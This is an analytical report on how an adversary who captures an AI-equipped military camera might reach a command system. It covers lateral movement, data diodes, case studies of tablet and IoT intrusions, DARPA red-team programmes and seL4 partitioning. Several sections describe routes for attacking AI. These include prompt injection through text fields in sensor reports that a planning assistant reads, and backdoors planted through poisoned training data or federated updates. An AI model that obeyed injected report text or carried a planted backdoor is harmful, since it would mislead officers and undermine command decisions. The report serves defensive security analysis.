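# Stopping a compromised edge AI sensor from spreading into a military command system

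## What is the danger of putting AI agents on military sensors?

Armed forces watch land, sea and air with large numbers of sensors, including cameras, radars and radio receivers. Traditionally, these sensors only collected pictures or signals and sent them to a command post, where people and computers worked out what was there. Increasingly, a small AI model on the sensor does the first part of that work. A camera that used to send video can now send a line of data such as "one truck, this position, heading north, 90 per cent confidence".

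Such a model is an *edge AI agent*. It runs on or beside a field device, interprets the sensor's data, and reports or acts on the result. The "edge" is the outer part of a network, where the data originates. The *command system* is at the centre and consists of the computers and staff tools that combine reports, support decisions and issue orders. The sensor is useless unless it is connected to the command system, but that connection creates the danger. An adversary who takes over one camera controls a machine that sends data to the command system and may share a network with dozens of others.

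### Why the processing moves to the sensor

Training an AI model takes enormous computing power, but running it takes far less. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), bases its account of edge AI on this difference. Developers train a model in a data centre, then compress it to fit on a small processor inside a drone or a camera. There it does only inference, which means applying what it has learned to new data.

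The military case for running AI on sensors starts with the fragility of radio links to distant computers. CSIS describes a drone that streams video to a command node dozens of miles away, which runs algorithms to detect threats and relays targeting data to artillery. This requires working radio links with enough capacity for video. In Ukraine, both sides have jammed such links, and Russian forces have jammed GPS across whole areas. If the link fails, a camera that relies on a distant server can no longer recognise a truck, but one with its own model can still do so and warn nearby soldiers. Sending less data also helps units hide, because enemy sensors can easily spot the antennas, generators and vehicles of a large command post.

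Even without jamming, if raw data has to travel to a headquarters for analysis, the warning may come back too late to help against an incoming drone.

CSIS recommends a hybrid that keeps central decision-making but gives front-line devices some autonomy for when communications fail. Reports therefore still flow to the centre. CSIS also concedes that edge AI may expand the *attack surface*, the set of points where an adversary can try to get in, but it does not explore how.

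### Why a sensor is easier to take than a headquarters

The most obvious danger comes from where sensors are placed. In October 2026 the US Army and Moroccan forces tested a small ground robot called FireAnt, which set out sensors that detect hostile drones. Trevithick (2026), in *FireAnt Mini Uncrewed Ground Vehicles Deploy Drone Detection Sensors*, reports a clear demand in the Army for sensors in very hostile forward areas. Such a sensor has no guard or locked door, whether or not it runs an AI model, so someone can pick it up, open it, alter it and put it back. Tampering is harder at a headquarters, which has sentries, and administrators who might notice a strange machine on the network.

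Enemy forces already capture other field equipment in this way. *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025), a report for Google's threat intelligence group, describes how a Russian military intelligence unit helped front-line troops exploit devices they had captured on the battlefield. In *Russia's Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine's Frontlines*, written for the London defence institute RUSI, Black relays a more serious claim from Ukraine's security service that the unit used captured devices to get into military networks. That claim comes from one party to the war, and the devices were mostly soldiers' phones and similar equipment. But the enemy can also capture cameras at the front, so they share the relevant weakness.

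Small devices are also harder to protect and monitor. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, studied AI agents running on a home network of lamps, switches, motion sensors and a camera. They point out that edge hardware often lacks the computing power for a full set of safeguards, and that a device cut off from the network leaves a gap in the records. When they switched off the wireless connection of a phone hosting one of the agents, they took 35.7 seconds to reach it again by a backup path. During that time the agent could not receive commands or publish a log of its actions. This figure comes from a home network and is a poor guide to military radios, which may be better engineered but which an enemy may also jam for hours.

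Edge processing also has a security advantage, according to the same study. An agent running in a distant cloud service gives the adversary a single point of attack, whereas a swarm of local agents forces the adversary to break into each one separately. But the swarm also lacks a single place where the defender can enforce rules, so the advantage lasts only as long as capturing one device does not give the adversary access to others.

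Cryptography does not solve this problem. A camera can sign its reports with a secret key, which lets the receiver check that they came from that camera and were not changed on the way. But an adversary who controls the camera can make it sign any report. In *Securing Edge & Physical AI*, Çakal and Özdemir (2026) propose an elaborate scheme for renewing keys among drones, robots and similar machines, so they have reason to emphasize what cryptography can do. They still list physical capture, malicious firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and false sensor data among the threats that also need other controls.

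### From one machine to the next

*Compromise* means that an adversary controls some or all of a device's software, keys or data. For example, an adversary who has copied a camera's key can impersonate the camera without being able to change its model, while one who has replaced the camera's software can do both.

*Lateral movement* is the spread of an adversary from one compromised machine to others, and each step is a *pivot*. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024), describes lateral movement as one of the most common techniques intruders use once inside a network. In its example, criminals in 2013 obtained the login details of a heating and air-conditioning contractor that an American retail chain had let into its network to monitor temperatures and energy use. They then pivoted to the tills and stole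 the details of about 40 million payment cards. Like a sensor's access, the contractor's access had a legitimate purpose and was of little value to a thief in itself, but it was not adequately separated from the valuable systems.

The standard answer is *segmentation*, which divides a network into zones and controls the traffic between them. For example, the NSA says an IT employee should have no access to the accounting department's part of the network. *Microsegmentation* divides the network further, into single devices or services, so that even two machines in the same department cannot reach each other without a reason. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends it in *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) because it assumes that breaches will occur and that design must limit the damage. Much of this control depends on software-enforced rules, which an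 administrator can write badly or an intruder can change.

A *one-way link* is hardware that can carry data in only one direction. Engineers also call it a *data diode*, after the electronic component that lets current pass one way. In the simplest version, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. No change of settings can reverse the link, because it has no parts for sending data back.

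### The Doc Ock problem

*The Doc Ock Problem*, by Owl Cyber Defense, proposes one-way links as the remedy for compromised edge AI. In its example, a force runs many small AI models at the edge, and an adversary compromises one of them, an image classifier on a camera. The company writes that "hardware must ensure the infection does not spread". Data diodes, which pass data in only one direction, would let the camera keep reporting to the command system while preventing the adversary from using the camera to take over that system. The reasoning is that an intruder normally operates a distant machine by sending it something and reading the reply, and a one-way link removes the reply, at least if there is no other *return path* (any channel by which data can flow back towards the device or whoever controls it).

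The name comes from Doctor Octopus, or Doc Ock, a villain in the Spider-Man stories. In the 2004 film *Spider-Man 2*, he is Otto Octavius, a physicist who handles dangerous material with four mechanical arms joined to his spine. The arms have an artificial intelligence of their own, and an inhibitor chip stops it from controlling him. After an accident destroys the chip, the arms persuade him to rob a bank to pay for rebuilding the reactor that caused the accident. In Owl's analogy, the arms are the sensors, Octavius is the central command, and the diode is the chip.

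Owl sells data diodes and *cross-domain solutions*, which are assessed systems that control and check the data passing between networks of different trust or classification. In its essay, Owl argues for buying the products it makes, but gives no test results and describes no fielded system. Its premise is still a common one, as the NSA and CISA also tell defenders to assume that some component will be compromised and to stop the intruder from spreading. Owl also calls for hardware to do this at the boundary of the command system.

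Owl Cyber Defense has since taken the design further. Its notice for a webinar on 5 November 2026, *Containing AI at the Tactical Edge*, describes a "dual-AI architecture", with edge AI on the low side (the less trusted network, here the one with the sensors) and decision-support AI on the high side (the more trusted network, where the staff work). Owl promises better data integrity, less delay and protection against manipulation, but gives no figures. The notice does not mention that if an AI model in the command system reads what an AI model on a sensor has written, a misleading report may shape the advice officers receive before any person has looked at it.

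### An illustrative network

In an invented example, forty cameras watch a stretch of border, in four sectors of ten. Each camera runs a classifier that recognises people and vehicles. Each sector has one *gateway*, a machine that collects the traffic from its ten cameras and sends it to a single fusion server. *Fusion* means combining reports from several sensors into one estimate, so that when four cameras along a road report a truck in turn, the server records one moving truck instead of four separate ones. The server sends this combined estimate to the command system, where a planning assistant built on a large language model (AI that reads and writes text) summarises the situation and drafts options for officers, who make the decisions.

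The designers of such a network would want AI on the cameras so the cameras can send short reports instead of video, which needs far more bandwidth. If one video stream takes roughly 4 megabits per second, forty take 160. If each camera instead sends a 500-byte report every second, all forty take 0.16 megabits per second, a thousandth as much. A weak or partly jammed radio link that could not carry the video might still carry the reports.

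An adversary can reach more reports by moving from a camera to a gateway, and then to the fusion server. One of the 40 cameras produces 2.5 per cent of the reports, a gateway handles 25 per cent, and the fusion server handles all of them. If the cameras sign their reports, an adversary on a gateway can delay or drop the reports from its ten cameras but cannot forge them without the keys. On the fusion server, even that limit may disappear, because the server's job is to replace the individual reports with its own statement.

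### Taking control and exerting influence

Suppose the enemy has captured camera 17, in the second sector, and put it back with altered software. Owl's analogy conflates two quite different possible consequences.

The enemy might move from the camera through the gateway and the fusion server to take control of the command system, where they could run their own software, read plans or issue orders in the system's name. They would need a flaw to exploit or a login to steal at each machine along the way, and usually some way to see the results of what they try.

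Attackers might instead leave every other machine alone and use camera 17 to send *false reports*, which are untrue messages that are correctly formatted and come from a genuine device. The camera might report an empty road while a column drives past, or a column when the road is empty. These reports travel by the normal reporting route and need neither a stolen login nor a reply, so the command system reaches a wrong conclusion while working as intended.

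The film contains both dangers, but Octavius is ruined mostly by the second, because the arms talk him into things. The comparison between the chip and the diode fails here because the chip held back what came from the arms to Octavius. The diode Owl proposes carries data from the sensors to the centre and blocks the other direction, so it leaves open the kind of channel the arms used to persuade him.

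Owl's essay warns of what may happen if sensors are "allowed to influence our central command", but its remedy is aimed at an adversary who takes over command. Sensors are meant to influence command, and a report that could never change a commander's mind would be useless. A defender can therefore hope to block control entirely but can only limit influence. Owl also proposes separate checks on the format and values of incoming data, which might catch an absurd report but could miss a plausible false one, such as a report that a road is empty.

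The planning assistant makes the two dangers harder to separate. A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of input, and it may mistake one for the other. *Prompt injection* is text or imagery supplied as data that the model treats as an instruction. If the enemy can use camera 17 to put its own words into a report, and the assistant obeys them, the enemy gains some control without breaking into any other machine. How much control depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. An assistant that only drafts text for officers can mislead them, while one that can also task drones or query other databases gives the enemy a way to do those things.

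## How could a compromised camera lead to the command system, and has it happened?

An adversary who controls camera 17 has six broad ways to affect the machines beyond it. Only some of these require replies from those machines, which matters because a one-way link protects the command system mainly by blocking replies.

### Six routes inward

The most familiar route is to log in as the camera. A camera normally proves its identity to the gateway with a password or a key, and whoever controls the camera can use the same credentials to open a *network session*, a two-way exchange between two machines. The adversary can then find out what else the gateway offers and try to use it. How much the adversary can reach depends on what the camera's account permits and on whether other machines accept the same login. A carefully configured network allows the account only to deliver reports. If the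 account can also open the gateway's settings, the adversary could interfere with the traffic of all ten cameras in the sector.

An adversary can also attack the software that reads the camera's messages. This software has to extract the time, position and type of object from each report. If it wasn't written to handle malformed data, such as a field much longer than it should be, the message may crash it or even make it run code hidden in the data. Images and video offer more opportunities for this than a 500-byte report with a few fixed fields, because their formats are far more complicated. The adversary needs to know a good deal about the receiving software, and can start learning about it from a stolen camera. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, points out that someone who extracts a captured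 device's firmware and communication protocols can use them to prepare attacks on the devices still in the field. The protocols also show what kind of message the gateway expects.

The adversary can send false reports without exploiting a flaw in the receiving software, and may not even have to take over the camera. Sen and Dasgupta (2026) note in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that false signals or replayed data can distort a model's conclusions while the model remains intact. But controlling the camera makes deception much easier, because the adversary can choose what camera 17 reports and when, instead of staging a scene in front of the lens.

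If a language model reads the reports, as the planning assistant does in the border network, the adversary can try to send it instructions in a report. The report needs a place for text, such as a remarks field or an attached picture of a sign. A report that contains only numbers and a choice from a fixed list of objects leaves very little room for instructions.

A slower route is to corrupt the model's training. Suppose the force retrains the classifier every few months on images from all forty cameras. Camera 17 could supply images with wrong labels, so that the next version fails to recognise a certain kind of truck. Alternatively, the force might use *federated learning*, in which each device trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. Sen and Dasgupta explain that a malicious participant can craft its changes to make the shared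 model less accurate, or to plant a *backdoor*, an error that appears only when the model receives a particular input. Because the server never receives the local data, it has trouble distinguishing a manipulated update from a genuine one sent by a camera that watches an unusual stretch of road.

If the developers approve and release the poisoned model, all forty cameras will install it as a genuine update. Oesch and colleagues note that checks on a model's origin won't catch a backdoor that arrives through the official release process, so the defender has to find it mainly by testing how the model behaves. A force that trains only on data from sources it controls closely is much less exposed to this attack. However, an adversary who reached the update server could send altered software to every camera without having to poison the training. Sen and Dasgupta warn that a compromised update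 server can spread malicious code widely.

An adversary who controls camera 17 may also reach its neighbours, cameras 11 to 20. If they share a local network, the adversary can try the same login or software flaw on each of them. Cameras that run identical models share weaknesses even if no network connects them. Someone who copies the model from a captured camera can work out which patterns fool it, and Oesch and colleagues expect the same patterns to work on other models built for the same task, even if their design differs somewhat.

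Spreading to neighbouring cameras lets the adversary produce false reports that agree with each other, though it does not in itself bring the adversary closer to the command system. An adversary who controls all ten cameras in a sector can also sign their reports with the cameras' own keys, which an adversary who controls only the gateway could not do.

| Route | Does it need a return path? | What a return path adds |
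|---|---|---|
| Network session with the camera's credentials | Yes. Ordinary sessions need messages in both directions even to begin. | Everything, as the route does not work without one. |
| Malformed data that triggers a flaw in receiving software | No. A single message may be enough. | The adversary can see whether the attack worked, correct mistakes, steer the machine and take data out. |
| False reports | No. | The adversary can see whether the command system believed them. |
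| Content that a language model reads as instructions | No, not to deliver the words. | The model's answers, or information it has looked up, can reach the adversary. |
| Poisoned training data or model updates | No, not to plant the poison. | The altered model can travel out to the cameras and do harm there. |
| Spread through neighbouring sensors | Not from the command side. Logging in to a neighbour needs a two-way link between the two cameras. | Little, unless the command side relays traffic from one camera to another. |

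Removing the return path therefore rules out only the network session. It makes an attack with malformed data much harder, because the adversary has to prepare everything in advance and cannot tell whether it worked. But code running on the fusion server could still delete or falsify data there without sending anything back.

Blocking network feedback hinders false reports less than the other attacks, because an adversary can observe the response directly. An adversary who sends a false report of an approaching column can tell whether the command system accepted it by watching the road for a patrol, and no network device can prevent that.

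### The captured tablets in Ukraine

The closest documented military case involves tablets. In August 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had blocked attempts by Russian military intelligence to enter the system the Ukrainian armed forces use to exchange combat data. It blamed Sandworm, a hacking group that Russian military intelligence controls. According to the SBU, the Russians captured Ukrainian tablets on the battlefield and planned to use the tablets' existing access to enter the system and spread malware.

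The Ukrainian military used these Android tablets to plan and carry out combat missions. Illia Vitiuk, who led the SBU's cyber security department, told NPR in *Inside Russia's attempts to hack Ukrainian military operations* that the Russians had planned for a long time and that some hacker groups had moved closer to the front to get hold of tablets.

The SBU identified nearly ten samples of malware. Its technical report describes at least seven new kinds, according to The Record's *Ukraine says it thwarted attempt to breach military tablets*. One gathered intelligence inside the network, two provided remote access, and another stole data from the tablets. Another collected information about connections to Starlink, the satellite internet service that many Ukrainian units relied on. Vitiuk told NPR that the settings of a Starlink terminal could help the Russians work out where a unit was.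 The Record also reports that the hackers wanted to use the tablets to infect other connected devices, a technique known as lateral movement.

At the end of that month, seven agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published their own analysis of the malware, which they called Infamous Chisel. CISA's *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report*, the American edition, confirms much of the Ukrainian account. The agencies linked the malware to Sandworm and found that it searched for data from applications specific to the Ukrainian military. It scanned the tablet's files about once a day and looked for configuration files every ten minutes. It also set up a hidden channel through Tor, a network that conceals the origin of traffic, so that a remote operator could log in to the tablet.

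The malware's most important feature for lateral movement was a scan of the local network, run about every two days, that listed the other machines it found and the services they offered. The agencies saw in this "a clear intention to interact with other nearby hosts". They inferred that intention from the software's design, and their analysis does not establish that anyone used the scan results to enter a second machine.

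The agencies rated the components as low to medium in sophistication and found little effort to hide them, perhaps because many Android devices have no software that would detect them. The main component replaced a legitimate part of the operating system, which required someone to have a high level of control over the tablet first. Physical possession could have helped the hackers gain that control, but the analysis does not describe how they did it. Some of the tools shared functions with VPNFilter, earlier malware that had infected hundreds of thousands of home and small-business devices by 2018.

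Cameras also appear in the analysis as possible further targets. The malware copied all the files of certain applications, including two from Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer of surveillance cameras. If a tablet's owner used one of these applications to watch a camera, the files might have helped the hackers watch it too.

Accounts differ on how far the attempt got. The SBU wrote that it had blocked the attempts, and The Record reported that the agency stopped the operation in the planning phase. NPR reported that early detection had prevented "full access" to the system, which leaves open whether the hackers had partial access. Vitiuk conceded that the Russians might have learned something about individual Starlink terminals, perhaps hundreds of them, which is hard to reconcile with an operation that never left the planning phase. Ukrainian security experts complained to NPR that the government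 had not been open enough about what the Russians had stolen in such breaches.

Vitiuk's main reassurance was that the military platforms are segmented, so no user can reach every component. A hacker with a captured tablet or a stolen login would therefore probably see only what its owner could see. This is plausible and is how segmentation should work. But Vitiuk headed the department responsible for the defence, so he had an interest in saying this, and no outside test of the segmentation is public.

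The evidence indicates that Russian hackers had working malware for the tablets, probably took some data and looked for a way further in. It does not show that they took over the combat data system. Black, for RUSI, relayed a claim that a Russian unit used captured devices to get into military networks, but in its own statement of August 2023 the SBU reported only attempts.

The tablets ran ordinary applications, not AI agents, and their officers needed to read information from across the front as well as send it. A camera only needs to send, so a well-designed network can give it much less access than a tablet. The case is good evidence that an enemy will capture field devices to exploit their logins and use them to look for neighbouring machines, but it provides no evidence about dangers specific to AI, such as a poisoned model.

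NPR reports that the Russians had earlier built a fake website for Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines battlefield information, to trick users into entering their passwords. They also broke into military email accounts and sent Delta users convincing false messages. An adversary who can get an officer's password by email has less reason to capture a camera.

### Cameras and similar devices on civilian networks

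Civilian cases show more clearly how an intruder gets from a minor device to valuable systems. The best-known account is Microsoft's *Corporate IoT* (2019). IoT stands for "internet of things", meaning everyday devices with a network connection. In April 2019 Microsoft's researchers found that a group they called Strontium had entered corporate networks through an internet phone, an office printer and a video decoder. Western governments identify Strontium as part of Russian military intelligence. None of the three devices was a camera, but the video decoder belongs to the receiving end of a camera system, where it converts a compressed video stream into pictures for a screen.

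In two of the break-ins, the owners had left the manufacturer's default password in place, and in the third they had not installed the latest security update. Once inside, the hackers listened to local network traffic and scanned for other insecure devices. They moved from one device to the next in search of accounts with more privileges. They left a small program on each device to keep their access, and the devices communicated with a server outside the network through which the hackers could return. Microsoft caught the intrusions early and could not determine their final purpose.

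*Camera off* (2025), by the security company S-RM, describes a ransomware attack that the company investigated and that involved a real camera. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to restore them. The criminal group, Akira, got into the network through a remote-access system, stole data, and moved to a Windows server. When it tried to run its ransomware there, security software detected and quarantined the file.

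Akira had already scanned the network and found several webcams and a fingerprint scanner. It broke into one of the webcams, which had serious security flaws. The webcam ran a small version of Linux, so it could run Akira's Linux ransomware. It had no security software, and S-RM doubts that its storage could have held any. From the webcam, Akira encrypted files across the network. The victim's security team did not notice the extra traffic between the webcam and the server because nobody was monitoring the webcam.

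Akira was already inside the network when it used the camera to get around a defence that covered the other machines. The case is still highly relevant to military sensors because it shows that a camera too small to protect can do serious damage to a well-protected server, if the network lets the camera open and change files there. Akira didn't need access to the camera's pictures, and nothing suggests that it looked at them.

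Many other camera hacks have little to do with lateral movement. In 2021 hackers gained access to 150,000 live cameras belonging to customers of the security company Verkada, which had neglected basic measures such as unique and complex passwords. Oesch and colleagues use this as their example of a real breach in edge AI, because the cameras ran AI models. The hackers could watch through the cameras and obtained audio recordings, street addresses and customers' Wi-Fi credentials. Those credentials might have let them into the customers' own networks, but Oesch and colleagues don't report that the hackers entered those networks or turned the cameras' AI against anything else.

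Attackers may also hijack a camera only to use its internet connection. According to Microsoft, the Mirai *botnet*, a large group of hijacked devices under common control, began in 2016 with internet cameras and home routers. Counting such incidents as evidence of spread into a central system would greatly overstate how well documented that danger is.

### Has an edge AI model itself served as the pivot?

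No public case shows an edge AI model itself helping an adversary get into the next machine. A model could do this if its output triggered a flaw in the fusion server, for example, or passed hidden instructions to a planning assistant. In the webcam attack, the intruders used the camera as a small Linux computer, and they could have done the same with a camera running an AI model without touching the model. Red teams, which play the adversary in security tests, have started with control of the camera software on a drone and a helicopter, but those were planned trials of isolation between systems inside the aircraft.

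The lack of cases is weak evidence that the danger is small. Attackers who can use a default password do not need to manipulate a neural network. Armed forces have only recently begun to connect many AI sensors to command systems, and they have good reason to keep breaches secret. A successful false report may also leave nothing for investigators to find. The Ukrainian and allied agencies could analyse malware from the tablets, but a camera that has been manipulated into reporting an empty road may appear to have made an ordinary mistake.

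In both civilian cases of lateral movement, the intruders worked through two-way network sessions, and the malware on the Ukrainian tablets depended on a channel back to its operators. A one-way link in the right place would have obstructed these attacks, which favours Owl's proposal. It would also have made the phones and tablets useless, but a camera can do its main job while only sending data. However, as far as the accounts show, none of these attackers faced a one-way link, so they had no reason to try malformed data or false reports instead. A defender therefore cannot judge from these cases how well those methods would work once the easiest route is closed.

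Realistic tests could help to fill the gap, and the obvious place to look for them is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, acknowledges that nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Earlier tests mostly took place in simulations or tidy physical surroundings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that the researchers usually had complete control of the data and access to the inner workings of the AI, which a real enemy might not have.

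SABER funds a red team that will attack AI systems in near-battlefield conditions. Its manager, the US Army officer Nathaniel Bastian, argues that researchers have concentrated too much on the model. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he listed other weak points, including the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. His presentation to prospective contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), marks eight kinds of attack along the path from sensor to model. For example, an adversary might alter the scene to poison training data, corrupt a sensor's feed, or get into the database that stores the images. This broad view fits a network of AI cameras well.

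The experiments themselves are narrower. The red team first attacks a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone. To measure its success, Bastian uses the formula

R = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

where R is the effectiveness of the red team. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T is the time needed to produce the attack, and C is its cost. Time and cost are on normalised scales, and the three weights, written θ, add up to one. A fast, cheap attack that badly degrades the system gives a high R.

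If the vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and an attack slows it to 10, P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is 2. A better attack that slows the vehicle to 5 kilometres an hour, at the same cost and in the same time, lowers P to 0.25 and raises R to 2.4. This 20 per cent improvement is the programme's target for the third of four experiments with each system. But R would not change if the red team also used the vehicle to break into the headquarters.

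This omission is deliberate. DARPA allows hacking and jamming as ways to reach the AI, but the effect has to be on the AI. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the agency rules out cyber attacks on the defending side's command nodes. Another question in the FAQ, which comes very close to the idea of a model as pivot, describes a malicious input that the AI processes correctly but whose output then causes a cyber effect in ordinary software downstream. DARPA replied that it was not interested in creating cyber effects.

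In another answer, DARPA says the red team may manipulate the AI's output so that a weakness in downstream code stops the system from working, as long as this has the intended operational effect. That could produce some evidence about malformed data, though probably only within one vehicle or drone. DARPA also says it will test poisoned data. But it tells contractors to assume that the vehicles operate independently, and the programme excludes language models. SABER is therefore likely to reveal more about how an enemy can mislead a single machine than about how a compromise spreads between machines.

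No results from SABER are public. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a contract on 1 February 2026 (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026), worth $3.9 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced its own two-year, $4 million contract, which includes field tests. SIGNAL Media gives a schedule of four months' preparation and nine months on ground vehicles, after which the red team repeats the work with drones. Counting from the BAE award, the drone tests would end around December 2027. The findings may still not become public, because SABER is classified Secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

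## Can a compromise be confined inside the device?

A camera with its own AI model is a small computer that runs several programs. On camera 17, one might run the classifier, another might hold the secret key and sign the reports, and a third might operate the radio. If they all run on an ordinary copy of Linux, an adversary who gets into the classifier and then takes over the operating system also gets the key and control of the radio. The adversary can then log in to the gateway as the camera, send the gateway malformed data or try to break into neighbouring cameras. Designers can prevent much of this by isolating the classifier in its own compartment.

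### How a separation kernel works

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the memory and decides which program runs. The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code, and a single flaw can give an intruder control of the whole machine. A *separation kernel* is far smaller and mainly divides one computer into partitions. Software in one partition cannot read or change another partition's memory, and it can send data to another partition only through channels the designers listed in advance.

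The best-documented kernel that can do this is seL4, which researchers in Australia developed. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, explains how seL4 controls access. A program can use an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it has a *capability*, which is a reference to the object combined with a set of rights over it. The kernel stores the capabilities, so programs cannot forge them. On camera 17, the classifier would have the right to send on one channel, and the signing program would have the right to receive on it. The classifier could then send its detections to the signing program, but it could not read the key, because it would have no capability for the memory that holds it.

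A partition can also hold a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. This lets designers keep complicated software they expect to have flaws, such as camera drivers, without rewriting it.

### What the proof covers

seL4's developers have produced machine-checked proofs about its roughly 10,000 lines of C code. The basic result is *functional correctness*, which means that the code behaves exactly as its specification describes. This rules out common flaws such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes data outside the memory reserved for it.

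Further proofs concern security. They start from a policy that lists what each component may do to each other component:

- *Authority confinement* means that no component ever gains a right that the policy does not give it.
- *Integrity* means that no component can change data unless the policy allows it to. If the classifier may only send messages to the signing program, it can change nothing there except the message buffer and the state of the thread that receives the message.
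- *Confidentiality* means that no component can learn about another without permission. The proof leaves out timing, so a program might still infer something from how long another takes to run.

The seL4 developers report that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since they finished proving its correctness in 2009. They have found defects in unverified versions, including those that run on multiple processor cores and those that support virtual machines on 64-bit Intel chips.

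The proofs also rest on assumptions, which the project lists in *What the Proofs Assume*. About 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, and the hardware must work as the model predicts and be free of tampering. Freedom from tampering is hard to guarantee for a camera at the front. An enemy who captures camera 17 may be able to replace the kernel along with everything else, or read the key directly from a chip. The proofs are useful against an enemy who gets in through software, for example over a wireless link.

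A proof also cannot correct a bad policy. If the designers mistakenly give the classifier access to the key, seL4 will allow that access.

### A compromised camera on a quadcopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS, 2012–2017) tested this kind of isolation on a device with a compromised camera. The contractors took a hobbyist quadcopter with a flight computer and added a separate mission computer to handle the camera and the link to the ground station. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the contractors' final report, describes an April 2017 demonstration in which a team attacked two versions of the software.

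Both versions ran the camera software in a Linux virtual machine, which the attackers could enter through an unprotected Wi-Fi link. In the unprotected version, a flaw let them reach memory outside the virtual machine. They found the keys that protected the radio link and overwrote them with their own. The legitimate ground station lost contact, and the attackers flew the aircraft to "hostile territory" and landed it.

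In the rebuilt version, seL4 kept the camera's virtual machine apart from the keys. The attackers got into the camera software again, but when they looked for the keys they saw only blank memory. They then started a program that copies itself until the computer runs out of capacity. This crashed the virtual machine and cut off their own access, but the flight controls and the radio link kept working. The operator restarted the camera software within seconds.

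DARPA's *HACMS* case study says the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code with formal methods, mathematical techniques for showing that software meets its specification. Rockwell Collins claims that the team wrote or rewrote all of it, though its own report describes handwritten drivers and an untrusted Linux system for the camera. The difference may come from how they counted the code. Rewriting code does not prove it correct. The team wrote most of the new components in Ivory, a programming language that prevents memory errors but does not ensure that a program makes the right decisions.

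DARPA later invited anyone to attack the quadcopter at the DEF CON hacking convention in August 2021. According to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, hackers could still break into the camera software, but none of them got from there to the flight controls. The organisers had disabled the drone so it could not fly. Hackers at a convention have far less time than a military intelligence service, so their failure adds only a little evidence to the earlier results.

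The quadcopter is a good model for camera 17 because its camera software also did simple recognition. It drew boxes around objects of a chosen colour, and only the coordinates of those boxes could pass from the camera partition to the rest of the aircraft. If camera 17 worked the same way, an adversary who controlled the classifier could not use the camera's key to open a session with the gateway. If the signing program also built each report itself from a few checked numbers, the adversary could hardly send malformed data either.

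But the camera partition on the quadcopter kept its own Wi-Fi link for sending video to the ground station. The kernel protected the flight controls from the camera, but it did not protect the ground station's computer from whatever an intruder might send over that link. The demonstration did not test such an attack. Camera 17 would have the same gap if its classifier could reach the network without going through a trusted partition.

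### The Little Bird helicopter

The contractors applied the same methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot military helicopter that can fly itself. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack it. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that a professional red team attacked the original version in 2013 and succeeded within an hour. The team exploited configuration and memory problems in components from other suppliers. Klein and colleagues write that it could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

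The engineers began the rebuild by moving the existing mission software, 87,000 lines of C++, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. They then split it up, giving the camera software and the data recorder each a partition with its own copy of Linux, and rewrote the flight guidance software in Ivory. They also added a component that accepts commands only from an authenticated ground station. By the end, the new technologies made up most of the helicopter's software. Boeing's engineers did most of this work, which is encouraging for teams that want to repeat it without seL4's inventors.

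DARPA then gave the red team six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter, and the team failed. Next, the team got access to the camera partition, to simulate an attack that had already succeeded there, but it could not get out of that partition. Klein and colleagues add that the team had full administrator rights in the partition, as well as all the source code and documentation.

DARPA says its contractors repeated this test in flight "with two test pilots at the controls", and that the red team was again unable to leave its partition. The contractors' papers on the flight, which took place on 9 February 2017, however, mention one safety pilot, who did not touch the controls because the helicopter was flying itself. Rockwell Collins also describes two separate attacks, only one of which tested the partitions.

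In the first, the red team plugged a tiny computer into the USB port where the data recorder normally stores its files. The computer acted as a keyboard and typed commands that installed a virus. On the original software, the virus spread from the data recorder to the camera controls and repeatedly sent the command to fold the camera away, which ruined the mission. On the rebuilt software, the virus could not leave the data recorder's partition.

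The second attack started in the camera software. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles the point on the ground where the camera is aimed. To simulate sabotage by a supplier, Boeing altered the camera software to report a false point on a mountain outside the permitted area. The partition did not stop this, because the helicopter's guidance needs that point from the camera. A separate component called a *geo-fence* did stop it. The geo-fence compares the helicopter's position and speed with the edges of a permitted rectangle, and it made the helicopter hover before it crossed the edge. It presumably would not have stopped an attack that used a false point inside the rectangle.

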